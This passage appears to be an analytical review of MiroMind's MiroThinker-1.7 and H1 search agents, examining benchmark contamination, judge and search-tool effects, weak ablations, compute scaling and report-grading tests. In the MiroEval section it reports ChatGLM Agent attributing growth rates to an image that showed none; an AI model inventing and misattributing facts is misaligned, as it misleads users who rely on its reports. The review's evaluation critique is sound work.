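Reporting the best of several configurations biases a score slightly upward, because the winner may also have been lucky. MiroMind used H1's highest-scoring computing budget for its headline score. Anthropic similarly reported Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score from its best single-agent configuration, which had extended thinking turned off.

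### Leaked answers

An agent that searches the live web can find the test's questions and answers. MiroMind blocks all the agent's tools from accessing websites it knows contain them, such as dataset pages on Hugging Face, and adds other sites to the blocklist as it finds them. OpenAI also blocked sites containing benchmark answers when it tested GPT-5.4.

A blocklist stops only leaks that someone has already found. Anthropic also checks finished attempts for signs of leaked answers, and its corrections give some idea of how much leaks matter. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists two changes made to the model's BrowseComp scores on 6 March, after an improved check found that it had reached some benchmark answers online. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, lists two more.

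| Model and setup | First score | Corrected score | Answers flagged | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 | marked wrong |
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 86.81% | 86.57% | 11 | rerun, 8 still right |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 | marked wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 82.62% | 82.07% | 11 | rerun, 5 still right |

The largest correction was 0.71 points, or nine questions. If H1 lost nine correct answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost none, H1's lead would fall from 29 questions to 20. In the reruns, Opus 4.6 could solve most of the flagged questions without the leak, so a leak doesn't always change the result.

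These corrections probably understate the total effect of leaks, because they count only the cases that Anthropic's original check missed and its improved one caught, and both may have missed others. MiroMind says it monitors for contamination, but it doesn't report how many answers it flagged or whether it reran questions after adding a site to its blocklist. H1 may also be more exposed to leaks than a single agent, because it can make several attempts, each with a chance of finding one. Its global verifier favors the answer with the most complete evidence, and a page that contains both the question and the answer could look like very strong evidence.

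*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured leaks on six medical tests, mostly with the open agent Tongyi DeepResearch. It distinguished between search results that only point to a benchmark, pages that contain a question's text or source, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

Leakage varied widely between tests. On MedMCQA, an older test that exam-preparation sites have copied many times, the agent opened a page with the answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. On the newer MedXpertQA, it did so for 23 of 2,450, or about 1%. When the agent found an answer to a MedMCQA question, it was right 98% of the time, compared with 84% when its searches had only pointed to a benchmark. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, also visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from MedQA, another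 old test.

Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That would be enough to explain H1's lead over Gemini if only H1 benefited. But the estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard, which may not be true. On MedQA, the agent scored 88% on questions where its searches pointed to a benchmark and 93% on the others, perhaps because it searches more when a question is hard. BrowseComp was also less than a year old when MiroMind released H1, so its answers had had less time to spread than those of old medical exams.

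The same study gives reasons not to rely on a blocklist alone. Searching for Hugging Face addresses misses copies on forums, teaching sites and question banks. On one of the tests, even a model judge that read the retrieved text missed about one in six of the leaks that human reviewers had confirmed, though it raised no false alarms.

The risk on BrowseComp is probably growing. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that papers, leaderboards and logs of repeated evaluations increasingly expose the benchmark's questions and answers. The paper doesn't estimate the effect, but its warning is a reason for caution when comparing H1's March score with the higher scores other developers published in the summer and autumn.

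Answers can also leak into a model's training data, and a search blocklist doesn't help with that. MiroMind generated its own training questions, which lowers the risk, but it let the agent search the live web during reinforcement learning. Its technical report doesn't describe any check for BrowseComp questions or answers in the training data.

### Judges, tools and budgets

MiroMind used GPT-4.1 to judge answers on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH, GAIA and DeepSearchQA. For Humanity's Last Exam, it followed the exam's official procedure and used o3-mini. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge that exam, so the H1 and Opus 4.6 scores come from different judges as well as different agents.

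A variant of BrowseComp makes it possible to measure how much the choice of judge affects scores. *BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, replaces the live web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents that people had checked, so that every agent searches the same material. Commercial search services change over time and don't reveal how they work. The test has 830 questions, and its public ranking, Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard*, provides two judges, GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen3-32B.

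The two judges gave different scores to the same answers. In the results file that Tevatron publishes, OpenAI's o3 scores 63.5% with GPT-4.1 as judge and 65.9% with Qwen3-32B. That 2.4-point difference is slightly larger than H1's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the six highest-scoring runs that both judges graded rank in the same order under each. The choice of judge therefore matters less when all systems share one than when each developer chooses its own.

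Search tools and software make a much bigger difference. The results below are all for GPT-5 on the same questions and documents, with Qwen3-32B as judge.

| Search method | Tested by | Searches per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches keywords | BrowseComp-Plus | 23 | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B, which matches meaning | BrowseComp-Plus | 22 | 71.7% |
| Mixedbread Search | Mixedbread | 21 | 74.1% |
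| Mixedbread Search | Agentica | 45 | 78.4% |

A better search method raised the score by 14 points without more searches. Agentica then gained another 4 points with the same model and search method, using about twice as many searches. The scores span nearly 21 points, far more than the gaps between the leading systems in MiroMind's BrowseComp table.

The way software presents search results to an agent also affects its scores. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. The agent can ask for more of a passage, and the program replaces repeated snippets with short references. In tests on three fixed collections with GPT-5.4, Qwen3.8-27B and Tongyi DeepResearch, the program gave every model higher accuracy than two other programs did on every test, without retraining.

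MiroMind took rival models' BrowseComp scores from the models' developers, who used different search tools, budgets and test dates. Anthropic's system card gives enough detail to compare one of these scores with MiroMind's.

| | MiroThinker-1.7 | Claude Opus 4.6, single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | one call per message | programs can call tools |
| Budget | 300 turns per episode, up to 5 restarts | 10 million tokens |
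| Long records | drops results after five turns | summarizes earlier work at 50,000 tokens |
| Protection against leaks | blocklist | blocklist and review of answers |

Opus 4.6 and MiroThinker both had sizable compute budgets. Anthropic found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens meaningfully improved Opus 4.6's accuracy, mainly because very hard questions need the extra tokens. MiroThinker would probably also have scored lower if it had been limited to a single episode.

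One argument for copying scores from other developers is that they know how to get the best from their own models, so their figures are likely to be higher than those MiroMind would have obtained by running the models in its own software. Another is that MiroMind would have had an obvious interest in the results of tests it ran itself. The drawback is that the comparison covers whole systems, including their search engines, so it is weak evidence of which model is better.

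MiroMind also missed two corrections to Opus 4.6's scores. In its launch post, MiroMind says it reports the "latest publicly available" results for competing models. Its table includes the GPT-5.4 score that OpenAI published on 5 March but still lists 84.0% for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic corrected to 83.7% on 6 March. It also lists 53.1% for Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, which Anthropic had lowered to 53.0% in February after finding three more leaked answers. Both errors are tiny and favour Anthropic, so they don't suggest that MiroMind was trying to make H1 look better.

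Opus 4.6's 91.3% on DeepSearchQA is an F1 score, according to Anthropic's system card, so H1's 80.6% is comparable only if MiroMind also used F1. Anthropic also notes that the results in its DeepSearchQA chart come from single runs, while MiroMind averaged three runs for MiroThinker-1.7.

### Outside tests

Anyone can download MiroThinker-1.7 and 1.7-mini, and MiroMind publishes its settings and evaluation scripts, so these two models are far easier to check than most of their rivals. But the papers that mention them seem to repeat MiroMind's figures. *LongSeeker* (2026), which presents another search agent, lists 1.7-mini at 67.9% on BrowseComp, 72.3% on BrowseComp-ZH and 80.3% on GAIA. All three match MiroMind's scores to the decimal, which would be very unlikely in a new run on the live web. *LongSeeker* did adopt MiroThinker's restarts, with up to five rounds.

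The main fixed-collection leaderboard doesn't help either, because Tevatron's results file had no entry for any MiroThinker model as of April 2026. It did include Tongyi DeepResearch, which the leaderboard's team ran with Qwen3-Embed-8B. That agent scored 44.5% in September 2025 and 51.9% in a second run that December, compared with the 43.4% reported for it on the original BrowseComp. The two tests are too different for these results to confirm the original score, but they do show that the agent performs well outside its developer's setup.

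MiroThinker is also missing from the main comparison in recent work by Vuong and colleagues, and from a recent chart by Chen and colleagues that compares DR Tulu 2 with other open models on cost and accuracy. Its absence from the chart is notable because the published BrowseComp score for 1.7-mini is 23 points higher than DR Tulu 2's.

The previous generation, MiroThinker 1.5, has had more attention. *MedProbeBench* (2026) tested how well AI systems write medical guidelines from evidence, and two versions of MiroThinker 1.5 placed in the top three. Tongyi DeepResearch did worse than most ordinary language models with search tools. The MiroThinker results are a good sign for the family on a task very different from BrowseComp's short-answer questions, but they aren't evidence for the scores of 1.7 or H1.

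No clearly independent test of H1 has turned up. *MiroEval* (2026) includes H1 and 1.7-mini, but it assesses research reports, and its name suggests a connection with MiroMind. H1's weights are closed, so an outside tester would have to use MiroMind's service and could not confirm which model, verifiers or computing budget produced the answers.

Cost may explain why nobody seems to have repeated the BrowseComp runs for the open models. At 200 tool calls per question, three runs of the full test take about 760,000 calls. A single run of 300 randomly chosen questions would take only about 60,000 and would measure 1.7-mini's score to within about five points. That couldn't separate the model from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored almost the same, but it would show whether 1.7-mini is far ahead of Tongyi DeepResearch.

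Testing MiroThinker on BrowseComp-Plus would avoid the fees and changing results of live search, and would let it use the same documents, search method and judge as its rivals. MiroThinker has a rule of dropping old results. Vuong and colleagues cite research in which the effect of such rules on accuracy depended on both the agent and the search method, so a fair test would run MiroThinker with and without the rule.

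## Experiments on what causes the gains

MiroMind credits mid-training with much of the improvement from MiroThinker-1.5 to 1.7, and its two verifiers with the improvement from 1.7 to H1. The usual test of such claims is an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one part and keeps everything else the same. MiroMind's technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, contains three relevant comparisons, but only the one on the local verifier comes close to an ablation.

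### MiroThinker-1.5-30B against 1.7-mini

MiroMind compared 1.7-mini with the older model, which also has 30 billion parameters, on five tests. It reports that 1.7-mini scored 16.7% higher on average and used about 43% fewer rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reports a 17.4% higher score with 61.6% fewer rounds.

MiroMind doesn't say whether these gains are percentage points or relative changes, but they are almost certainly relative. *LongSeeker* lists scores for both models on three tests, with gains of 11.8, 5.5 and 8.3 points. If those three tests are among the five and the exam score rose by 17.4 points, the score on the fifth test would have had to rise by about 40 points for the average gain to be 16.7. If the exam gain is relative, the score rose from about 31.0% to 36.4%, or 5.4 points.

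The table compares the gains at both model sizes. The scores for the larger 1.5 model come from MiroMind's model card, *MiroThinker v1.5 30B*. The 31.0% was calculated above. The GAIA scores may cover slightly different sets of questions.

| Test | 1.5-30B | 1.7-mini | Relative gain | 1.5-235B | 1.7 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 56.1% | 67.9% | 21% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 6% |
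| BrowseComp-ZH | 66.8% | 72.3% | 8% | 71.5% | 75.3% | 5% |
| GAIA | 72.0% | 80.3% | 12% | 80.8% | 82.7% | 2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 31.0% | 36.4% | 17% | 39.2% | 42.9% | 9% |

The small model gained about 15% on average over these four tests and the large one about 6%. MiroMind based its comparison on the small model, which improved more. Small models may have more to learn, but some of the extra gain may also come from preference distillation from a stronger model, a training step MiroMind describes only for 1.7-mini.

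Mid-training is only one of several changes between the versions. MiroMind also introduced new training questions and changed its reinforcement learning. MiroMind calls mid-training new in 1.7, while *LongSeeker* lists continued pretraining, its name for this kind of stage, for both 1.5 and 1.7. MiroMind is the better authority on its own models, but the discrepancy is another reason to test mid-training directly.

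MiroMind may also have scored the two versions under different rules on leaked answers. For 1.5, it searched every tool result for canary strings, markers that benchmark authors put in their files to make leaks detectable, and counted any attempt in which one appeared as wrong. The 1.7 report describes monitoring and a blocklist but no such penalty. The effect on the scores is probably small, but it would favour the newer model.

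The fall in rounds has other possible explanations. *Introducing MiroThinker 1.5*, MiroMind's launch post for the older version, says the company deliberately reduced the reward for reasoning through a problem in one go, rewarded the model for looking up evidence for each key judgement, and penalized confident answers without a source. This training may have led version 1.5 to take many rounds, and some of the fall in 1.7 may come from reversing that effect. MiroMind also lowered the limit on tool calls per task from 400 to 300, which shortens attempts that would otherwise have gone past 300.

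A clean test would train the same starting model with and without mid-training and keep the later stages the same. Another 30-billion-parameter search agent was tested this way up to the fine-tuning stage. With mid-training, its average over four tests rose from 42.8% to 47.4%. Its BrowseComp score rose by 5.7 points, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by one point. Reinforcement learning then raised the average further and cut tool calls from about 101 to 90 per question. So mid-training could plausibly explain part of 1.7-mini's gain on BrowseComp. The evidence is weaker for its gain on Humanity's Last Exam, and reinforcement learning can also shorten searches.

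### The local verifier on hard questions

In its most informative experiment, MiroMind tested a version of H1 with only the local verifier, which prompts the agent to explore alternatives during the search, on 295 BrowseComp questions that MiroThinker-1.7 "frequently fails". Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, and the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211. The standard error of the 26.4-point gain is about 4 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain all of it.

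However, choosing questions by the baseline's failures can produce an apparent gain even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose 1.7 has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 questions. It tries each one three times, and a researcher keeps those it failed at least twice. About 100 questions remain, and 1.7 solved them in only 25% of its attempts. If the same model tries them again, it will score about 50%. The 25-point gain appears because the researcher selected questions on which 1.7 had been unlucky.

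This problem disappears if the baseline score of 32.1% comes from new runs, but MiroMind doesn't say whether it does. If MiroMind had kept the questions that 1.7 failed at least twice in three runs and reused those runs, each question's score would be either zero or one in three. An average of 32.1% would then mean that 1.7 had failed all three runs on only about 4% of the questions, which is unlikely on a test this hard. MiroMind therefore probably used new runs or a different selection rule.

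New runs would not remove a second selection effect, which comes from testing on questions that 1.7 usually gets wrong. If two agents each score 74% and their failures are unrelated, the second would still score about 74% on the questions that the first always fails. It would look far better on those questions, although the two agents are equally good overall. The local verifier works with the same model as 1.7, so its failures should overlap much more with those of 1.7. But the selected questions can still include many of the answers that the verifier corrects and few of those it spoils.

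The local verifier's gain of 26.4 points on the 295 hard questions equals about 78 more correct answers, or 6.2 points on the full test of 1,266 questions. The complete H1 system gained 14.2 points on the full test, or about 180 answers. If the local verifier does equally well on the hard questions as part of the full system, those questions account for about 43% of H1's gain.

Its effect on the other 971 questions is unknown. In an average run, MiroThinker-1.7 fails about 329 questions on the full test, about 200 among the 295 hard questions and 129 among the other 971. The next table shows how much the total depends on the results for those 971 questions.

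| Assumed effect on the other 971 questions | Answers gained on the full test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils 3% of right answers and fixes none | 53 | 4.2 points |
| No effect | 78 | 6.2 points |
| Fixes the same share of failures as on the hard questions (39%) | 128 | 10.1 points |

MiroMind could have replaced these assumptions with a measurement by running the same version of H1 on the whole test.

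### What the fall in steps means

MiroMind takes the drop from 1,185 steps to 211 as a sign that each step became more effective. But the step counts include every retry, and a BrowseComp episode ends after at most 300 turns. To average 1,185 steps, MiroThinker-1.7 must have restarted about three times per question, and at least 885 of those steps came after the first episode.

If the version with the local verifier never restarted, avoiding restarts would account for at least 885 of the 974 steps saved, or 91%. The first episode could then have shortened by at most 89 steps, from 300 to 211. That saving of up to 30% would still be useful, but it is far smaller than the 82% in the headline comparison.

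Fewer restarts can be a benefit, since an agent that notices a bad lead at turn 50 may finish in one episode instead of four. But MiroThinker-1.7 restarts when it hasn't produced a valid answer, so an instruction to commit to the best available answer by turn 200 would also sharply reduce restarts. Running 1.7 with that instruction would show how much of the reduction requires a verifier, and whether committing earlier changes accuracy.

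When Zeng and colleagues told GLM-4.5 to keep exploring after its first answer, its tool use more than doubled, whereas similar prompts came with shorter searches in MiroThinker-1.7. This may be because GLM-4.5 tended to stop too early, while MiroThinker-1.7 often ran to its limit on the hard questions.

Fewer steps also don't necessarily mean less computing. MiroMind doesn't say whether the 211 steps include the local verifier's work. Even with any steps its verifier saves, the full H1 system uses 16 times the baseline computing by default.

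### Accuracy and computing

MiroMind's third comparison varies H1's computing budget on BrowseComp. H1 scored 85.9% with 16 times the baseline and 88.2% with 64 times. Going from 16 to 64 takes two doublings, so the gain per doubling is

(88.2 − 85.9) / log₂(64 / 16) = 2.3 / 2 = 1.15 points

Each doubling of compute adds about 15 correct answers. MiroMind describes the relationship as log-linear, meaning every doubling adds the same number of points.

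H1 can't keep gaining 1.15 points per doubling indefinitely, since it would reach 100% at roughly 78,000 times the baseline. The gains should shrink well before then, because extra attempts fix the easier failures first. No attempt finds the answer to a growing share of the questions that remain.

Faulty questions also limit how high an agent can score. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 errors among 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the version of the test with a fixed document collection. Some reference answers lacked support for a condition in the question, and some questions had several valid answers. If the original BrowseComp has a similar error rate, an agent that researched every question perfectly could still lose up to 5 points.

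Another way to extend the curve is to assume that more computing removes a constant share of the remaining errors. H1's error rate fell by about 16%, from 14.1% to 11.8%, when its computing increased fourfold. The two assumptions give very similar forecasts at first.

| Computing, relative to baseline | Constant gain in points | Constant share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (measured) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
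| 64 times (measured) | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 256 times | 90.5% | 90.1% |
| 1,024 times | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| 4,096 times | 95.1% | 93.1% |

At 256 times the baseline, the forecasts differ by only 0.4 points, less than the standard error of a BrowseComp score. A run of that size, four times MiroMind's largest, would therefore hardly distinguish them.

Tests with smaller compute budgets would reveal more about the verifiers. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the two scores imply 81.3% at the baseline, 7 points above MiroThinker-1.7. If the baseline is the compute 1.7 normally uses, then either H1 gains those 7 points without extra compute or its score rises faster at first. In the second case, H1 would have gained about 3 points per doubling up to 16 times the baseline and 1.15 per doubling after that, so the gains would already be shrinking. MiroMind doesn't define the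 baseline, so either explanation is possible. It also doesn't say how H1 divides the extra compute between new attempts, longer searches and more checking.

### One gain, two verifiers

In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind credits the same 14.2-point gain on BrowseComp first to the local verifier and then to the global verifier. It contrasts the 26.4-point gain on the hard questions with the 14.2-point gain on the full test, and infers that the local verifier is especially effective on difficult problems. It then lists the 14.2 points among the improvements from the global verifier, which reviews the evidence and chooses the final answer.

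The figure is the difference between H1's 88.2% and 1.7's 74.0%. It therefore measures the complete system, with both verifiers and the largest computing budget. At that budget,

L + G + I = 14.2

where L is the gain from the local verifier alone, G is the gain from the global verifier alone, and I is the effect of combining them. I could be negative if both verifiers fix many of the same errors. It could be positive if the local verifier finds right answers that the global verifier then recognizes. MiroMind has measured L on 295 selected questions and has published no measurement of G or I.

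The inference about difficult problems doesn't follow either, because a set of questions with more errors leaves more room for a gain in points. The local verifier removed 39% of 1.7's errors on the hard questions, a smaller share than the 55% that the complete H1 removed on the full test.

The same problem affects other tests. MiroMind credits the global verifier with gains of 8.3 points on SEAL-0, 7.5 on FrontierScience-Olympiad and 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, but these are the differences between the complete H1 and 1.7. In its launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind attributes the drop in the number of steps to "the verifier" without saying which one. The technical report gives step counts only for the version with the local verifier.

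MiroMind also does not compare H1 with the simplest alternative at equal compute. An agent given 16 times the compute could make many separate attempts and return the most common answer, with no verifier. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of H1's gain comes from checking and how much from making more attempts.

### Tests on other search agents

Outside experiments show that majority voting helps some agents much more than others. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, voting among eight attempts more than doubled GLM-4.5's accuracy on BrowseComp, while K2 stayed near 10% with eight attempts and reached only 15.2% with 32. Voting could therefore account for anywhere from almost none to all of H1's gain, and its share can't be inferred from other agents' results.

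As with GLM-4.5, adding a verifier was a better use of computing for K2 than adding votes. Having a verifier assess the original eight answers added 8 points with about 77 more tool calls, while going from eight votes to 32 added 5 points with about 370 more.

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison of ways to choose an answer. They had GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash make four attempts at each question, then applied every method to the same attempts. Their own method, FineVerify, splits a question into conditions and searches for evidence on each. It marks each condition as supported, not found or contradicted, and picks the answer with the largest share of supported conditions. It stops early if an answer meets every condition.

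| Method | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5-mini, four tests | Gemini 3 Flash, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 49.5% | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common answer | 49.5% | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| Answer with the highest self-reported confidence | 59.5% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| Model combines the four answers | 59.5% | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| Verifier gives each answer one overall score | 58.0% | 64.7% | 75.2% |
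| FineVerify checks each condition | 60.5% | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify beat voting by 11 points on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5-mini. But choosing the answer the agent was most confident in, with no separate check, scored only a point lower than FineVerify, a gap too small to separate the two methods on 200 questions. This is a problem for MiroMind's argument that the best-supported answer should be chosen over the one the agent is most confident in. H1 therefore needs to be compared with selection by confidence as well as with voting.

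Careful checking mattered more as the number of attempts grew. With 16 attempts, FineVerify reached 70.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, while voting stayed nearly flat and selection by confidence improved little after its early gains. From 4 to 16 attempts, FineVerify gained almost 5 points per doubling, compared with 1.15 for H1, although H1 started from a much higher score.

Another of the researchers' tests supports MiroMind's emphasis on complete evidence. When FineVerify treated conditions with no evidence as supported, GPT-5-mini's score on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely better than a single attempt. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from requiring positive support for each condition, rather than from rejecting answers that the evidence contradicted.

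Zhao and colleagues also separated finding a right answer from recognizing it:

accuracy = coverage × selection accuracy

Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one attempt is right. Selection accuracy is how often the system picks a right answer when there is one among the attempts. FineVerify's selection accuracy for GPT-5-mini on BrowseComp-Plus was 99.2%, so coverage was about 61%. Almost all the remaining errors were on questions that all four attempts had missed, so better selection could hardly help.

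The same calculation for H1 would show whether MiroMind should improve its search or its final choice of answer. If H1 finds a right answer for 89% of questions and chooses it 99% of the time, its score of 88.2% is limited mainly by the search. The score could also mean that H1 finds a right answer for 98% of questions and chooses it 90% of the time, in which case the final choice is the main limit.

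These outside studies support the principle behind the global verifier, which MiroMind has not tested alone, but they provide less evidence about the local verifier. Zeng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues checked answers only after the agent had finished an attempt. Zeng and colleagues mention checking each step as possible future work.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Four versions of the system, each with the same total computing, would separate the effects of the verifiers:

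| Version | During the search | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary MiroThinker-1.7 | majority vote |
| B | local verifier | majority vote |
| C | ordinary MiroThinker-1.7 | global verifier |
| D (H1) | local verifier | global verifier |

The budget must include the verifiers' own searches and text. A's lead over a single run of 1.7 would show the benefit of extra attempts. B minus A would give the effect of the local verifier, and C minus A the effect of the global verifier. If D's gain over A were larger than the gains of B and C combined, each verifier would be making the other more effective. Repeating A with selection by confidence would provide a stronger baseline for judging the verifiers.

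All versions should answer the same questions, chosen at random rather than from those 1.7 had failed. With 400 questions and scores near 85%, the standard error of the difference between two versions would be about 2.5 points, or less if they were compared question by question. A 5-point effect would be detectable, but smaller effects would need the full test. Recording coverage, selection accuracy and restarts would also show where each gain arose.

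Only MiroMind can run versions B, C and D, because it hasn't released the verifiers. Anyone can run version A with the open weights of MiroThinker-1.7. If voting alone brought that model to 80%, extra attempts would account for 6 of the 11.9 points that H1 gains at its default budget, provided version A and H1 used the same amount of compute. Outsiders can't match that budget until MiroMind defines its baseline.

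## Research reports and forecasts

People often ask a research agent for work that has no short, known answer, such as a comparison of suppliers or a prediction of next month's gold price. MiroMind offers two kinds of evidence that its agents do such work well: grades that model judges gave to long reports, and three published forecasts that came true. H1's reports rank first or second in the two report tests, but MiroMind staff helped design both. The forecasts are much weaker evidence than the report tests.

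### How DeepResearchEval writes and grades its tasks

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write research tasks and grade the resulting reports automatically. A language model invents people with particular jobs and interests, then writes questions they might ask. Ten fields, with five people per field and four tasks per person, give 200 tasks. Each must require several rounds of searching and evidence from different kinds of sources. One task is to report the nutritional quality, additives and sodium levels of leading plant-based meat products in the US and the EU, with comparative tables and public-health recommendations.

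Two filters remove easy tasks. A model first judges whether a task needs current information from several sources. Another model then tries to answer without searching, and the software drops the task if the answer is good. The filters left 155 tasks. Seven experts with doctorates reviewed them, and 80% of the tasks had the approval of at least four experts. The researchers kept the 100 tasks that the experts ranked highest.

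A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the quality of each report on coverage, insight, clarity and how well it follows the instructions. It also invents one to three dimensions for the particular task. For the plant-based meat task, one is how rigorously the report decides which products count as ultra-processed. The judge breaks each dimension into criteria and combines the scores:

Quality = Σ W_d Σ w_dc s_dc

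Here s_dc is the score from 0 to 10 on criterion c of dimension d, w_dc is that criterion's weight, and W_d is the dimension's weight. The dimension weights add up to 1, as do the criterion weights within each dimension. If a report earns 8 on dimensions worth 75% of the total and 4 on the rest, its quality score is 7. The judge has instructions to ignore factual accuracy, so a well-organized report full of errors could still score highly.

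A separate agent checks the facts. It picks out statements about details such as numbers, dates and events, searches the web for evidence, and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The factuality score is the share of statements labelled right, so a statement labelled unknown lowers the score as much as one labelled wrong.

When four experts labelled 80 statements, the agent agreed with them on 73%. An expert then re-examined 20 disagreements with help from GPT-5.2 and sided with the agent in 70% of them, so the agent's accuracy may be higher than 73%. But the agent runs on GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, so the second check was not fully independent. Some of the agent's errors came from being too strict. For example, it labelled a cost range for medical triage software unknown even though it had found a source that gave exactly that range.

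### H1 against ChatGPT

MiroMind generated 50 new queries with this method and compared its agents with ten others. It doesn't mention any expert review of the new queries or name the judge models. The table gives the leading results from *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, along with those for Claude. The overall score is the average of the other two scores.

| System | Report quality | Factuality | Overall |
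|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research | 76.4 | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 75.4 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 72.3 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research | 76.0 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 69.9 | 66.2 | 68.0 |

MiroMind claims "state-of-the-art report quality" for H1, but H1 leads ChatGPT by only 0.4 points on quality across 50 queries. ChatGPT leads by 6.4 points on factuality. About 21% of the statements in H1's reports failed the factuality check, compared with 14.5% for ChatGPT. Someone relying on a report would probably care more about that difference than about the one in quality.

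The verifiers also seem to have helped very little here. H1 beat MiroThinker-1.7 by half a point overall, compared with 14 points on BrowseComp. The two tests use different scales, but even the small 1.7-mini came within about a point of H1. One likely reason is that a report contains dozens of separate statements and no single answer to check against a list of clues.

### MiroEval

MiroMind's own test, *MiroEval*, grades how an agent did its research as well as what it wrote. It has 100 tasks, 70 with text only and 30 with attachments such as photographs, PDFs or spreadsheets. MiroMind based 65 tasks on patterns in what people asked during internal testing of its system, and rewrote them so that no original query appears. Software generated the other 35 from current news and examples of user queries.

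The grading of quality and facts closely follows DeepResearchEval. For tasks with attachments, the software first extracts key facts from the files so that the judge can check whether a report used them properly. One task supplied an image that showed only the names and ranks of 50 fast-growing software companies. ChatGLM Agent reported growth rates and attributed them to the image, and the judge gave it 0.5 out of 10 on the relevant criterion. But the dimension containing that criterion had a weight of 8%, so even a zero on the whole dimension would have lowered the total score by only 8 points out of 100.

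Half of the process score covers the search, including its breadth, depth and efficiency, and the other half compares the record of the search with the finished report. In one task, agents had to identify the main employers of graduates from China's elite universities using incomplete public data. H1 decided early which kinds of jobs to count. It concluded that the evidence supported a list of major employers but not a reliable top ten, and the judge rewarded it for not going further.

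H1 scored 87.0 for carrying its findings into the report but only 63.3 for whether the report's conclusions could be traced back to the search. No other system scored higher on either measure in the text-only tasks. Process scores also depend on how much of its work a product shows users. A product that displays only a brief summary of its searches could lose points for steps it took, so part of H1's advantage may come from showing more detail.

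H1 finished first among 13 systems with 76.6, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research at 74.8. The overall score for each task set is the average of quality, factuality and process.

| System | All tasks | Overall, attachments | Overall, text | Process, text | Factuality, text | Quality, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 81.1 | 76.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.8 | 70.2 | 76.7 | 73.1 | 83.3 | 73.8 |
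| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 72.7 | 79.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 69.3 | 68.1 | 69.9 | 67.1 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 67.3 | 66.4 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 69.8 | 67.3 |

OpenAI again leads on factuality in the text-only tasks, although the fact-checker found a slightly smaller share of errors in H1's reports. It judged 161 of H1's 4,580 statements wrong (3.5%), compared with 170 of OpenAI's 4,001 (4.2%). H1 scored lower because the checker could neither confirm nor refute 14.7% of its statements, compared with 12.4% of OpenAI's.

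The text-only ranking also depends on how much each part counts. If factuality made up half of the score and the other two parts a quarter each, H1 and OpenAI would tie at 78.4.

H1's lead varies with the source of the tasks:

| Tasks | Number | H1 | OpenAI Deep Research | H1's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, based on MiroMind's internal testing | 35 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 1.8 |
| Text, generated from news trends | 35 | 79.0 | 79.3 | −0.3 |
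| Attachments, based on MiroMind's internal testing | 30 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 4.3 |

H1 leads only on the tasks modelled on MiroMind's own testing. The 30 tasks with attachments account for about 70% of its overall lead. MiroMind may have built its agent around the kinds of requests its testers made, which would be sensible product design but would also favour H1 on these tasks. H1 could instead be better at hard tasks, since nearly every system scored lower on the tasks based on internal testing. With about 30 tasks in each group, chance could also explain much of the pattern.

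### The authors and their safeguards

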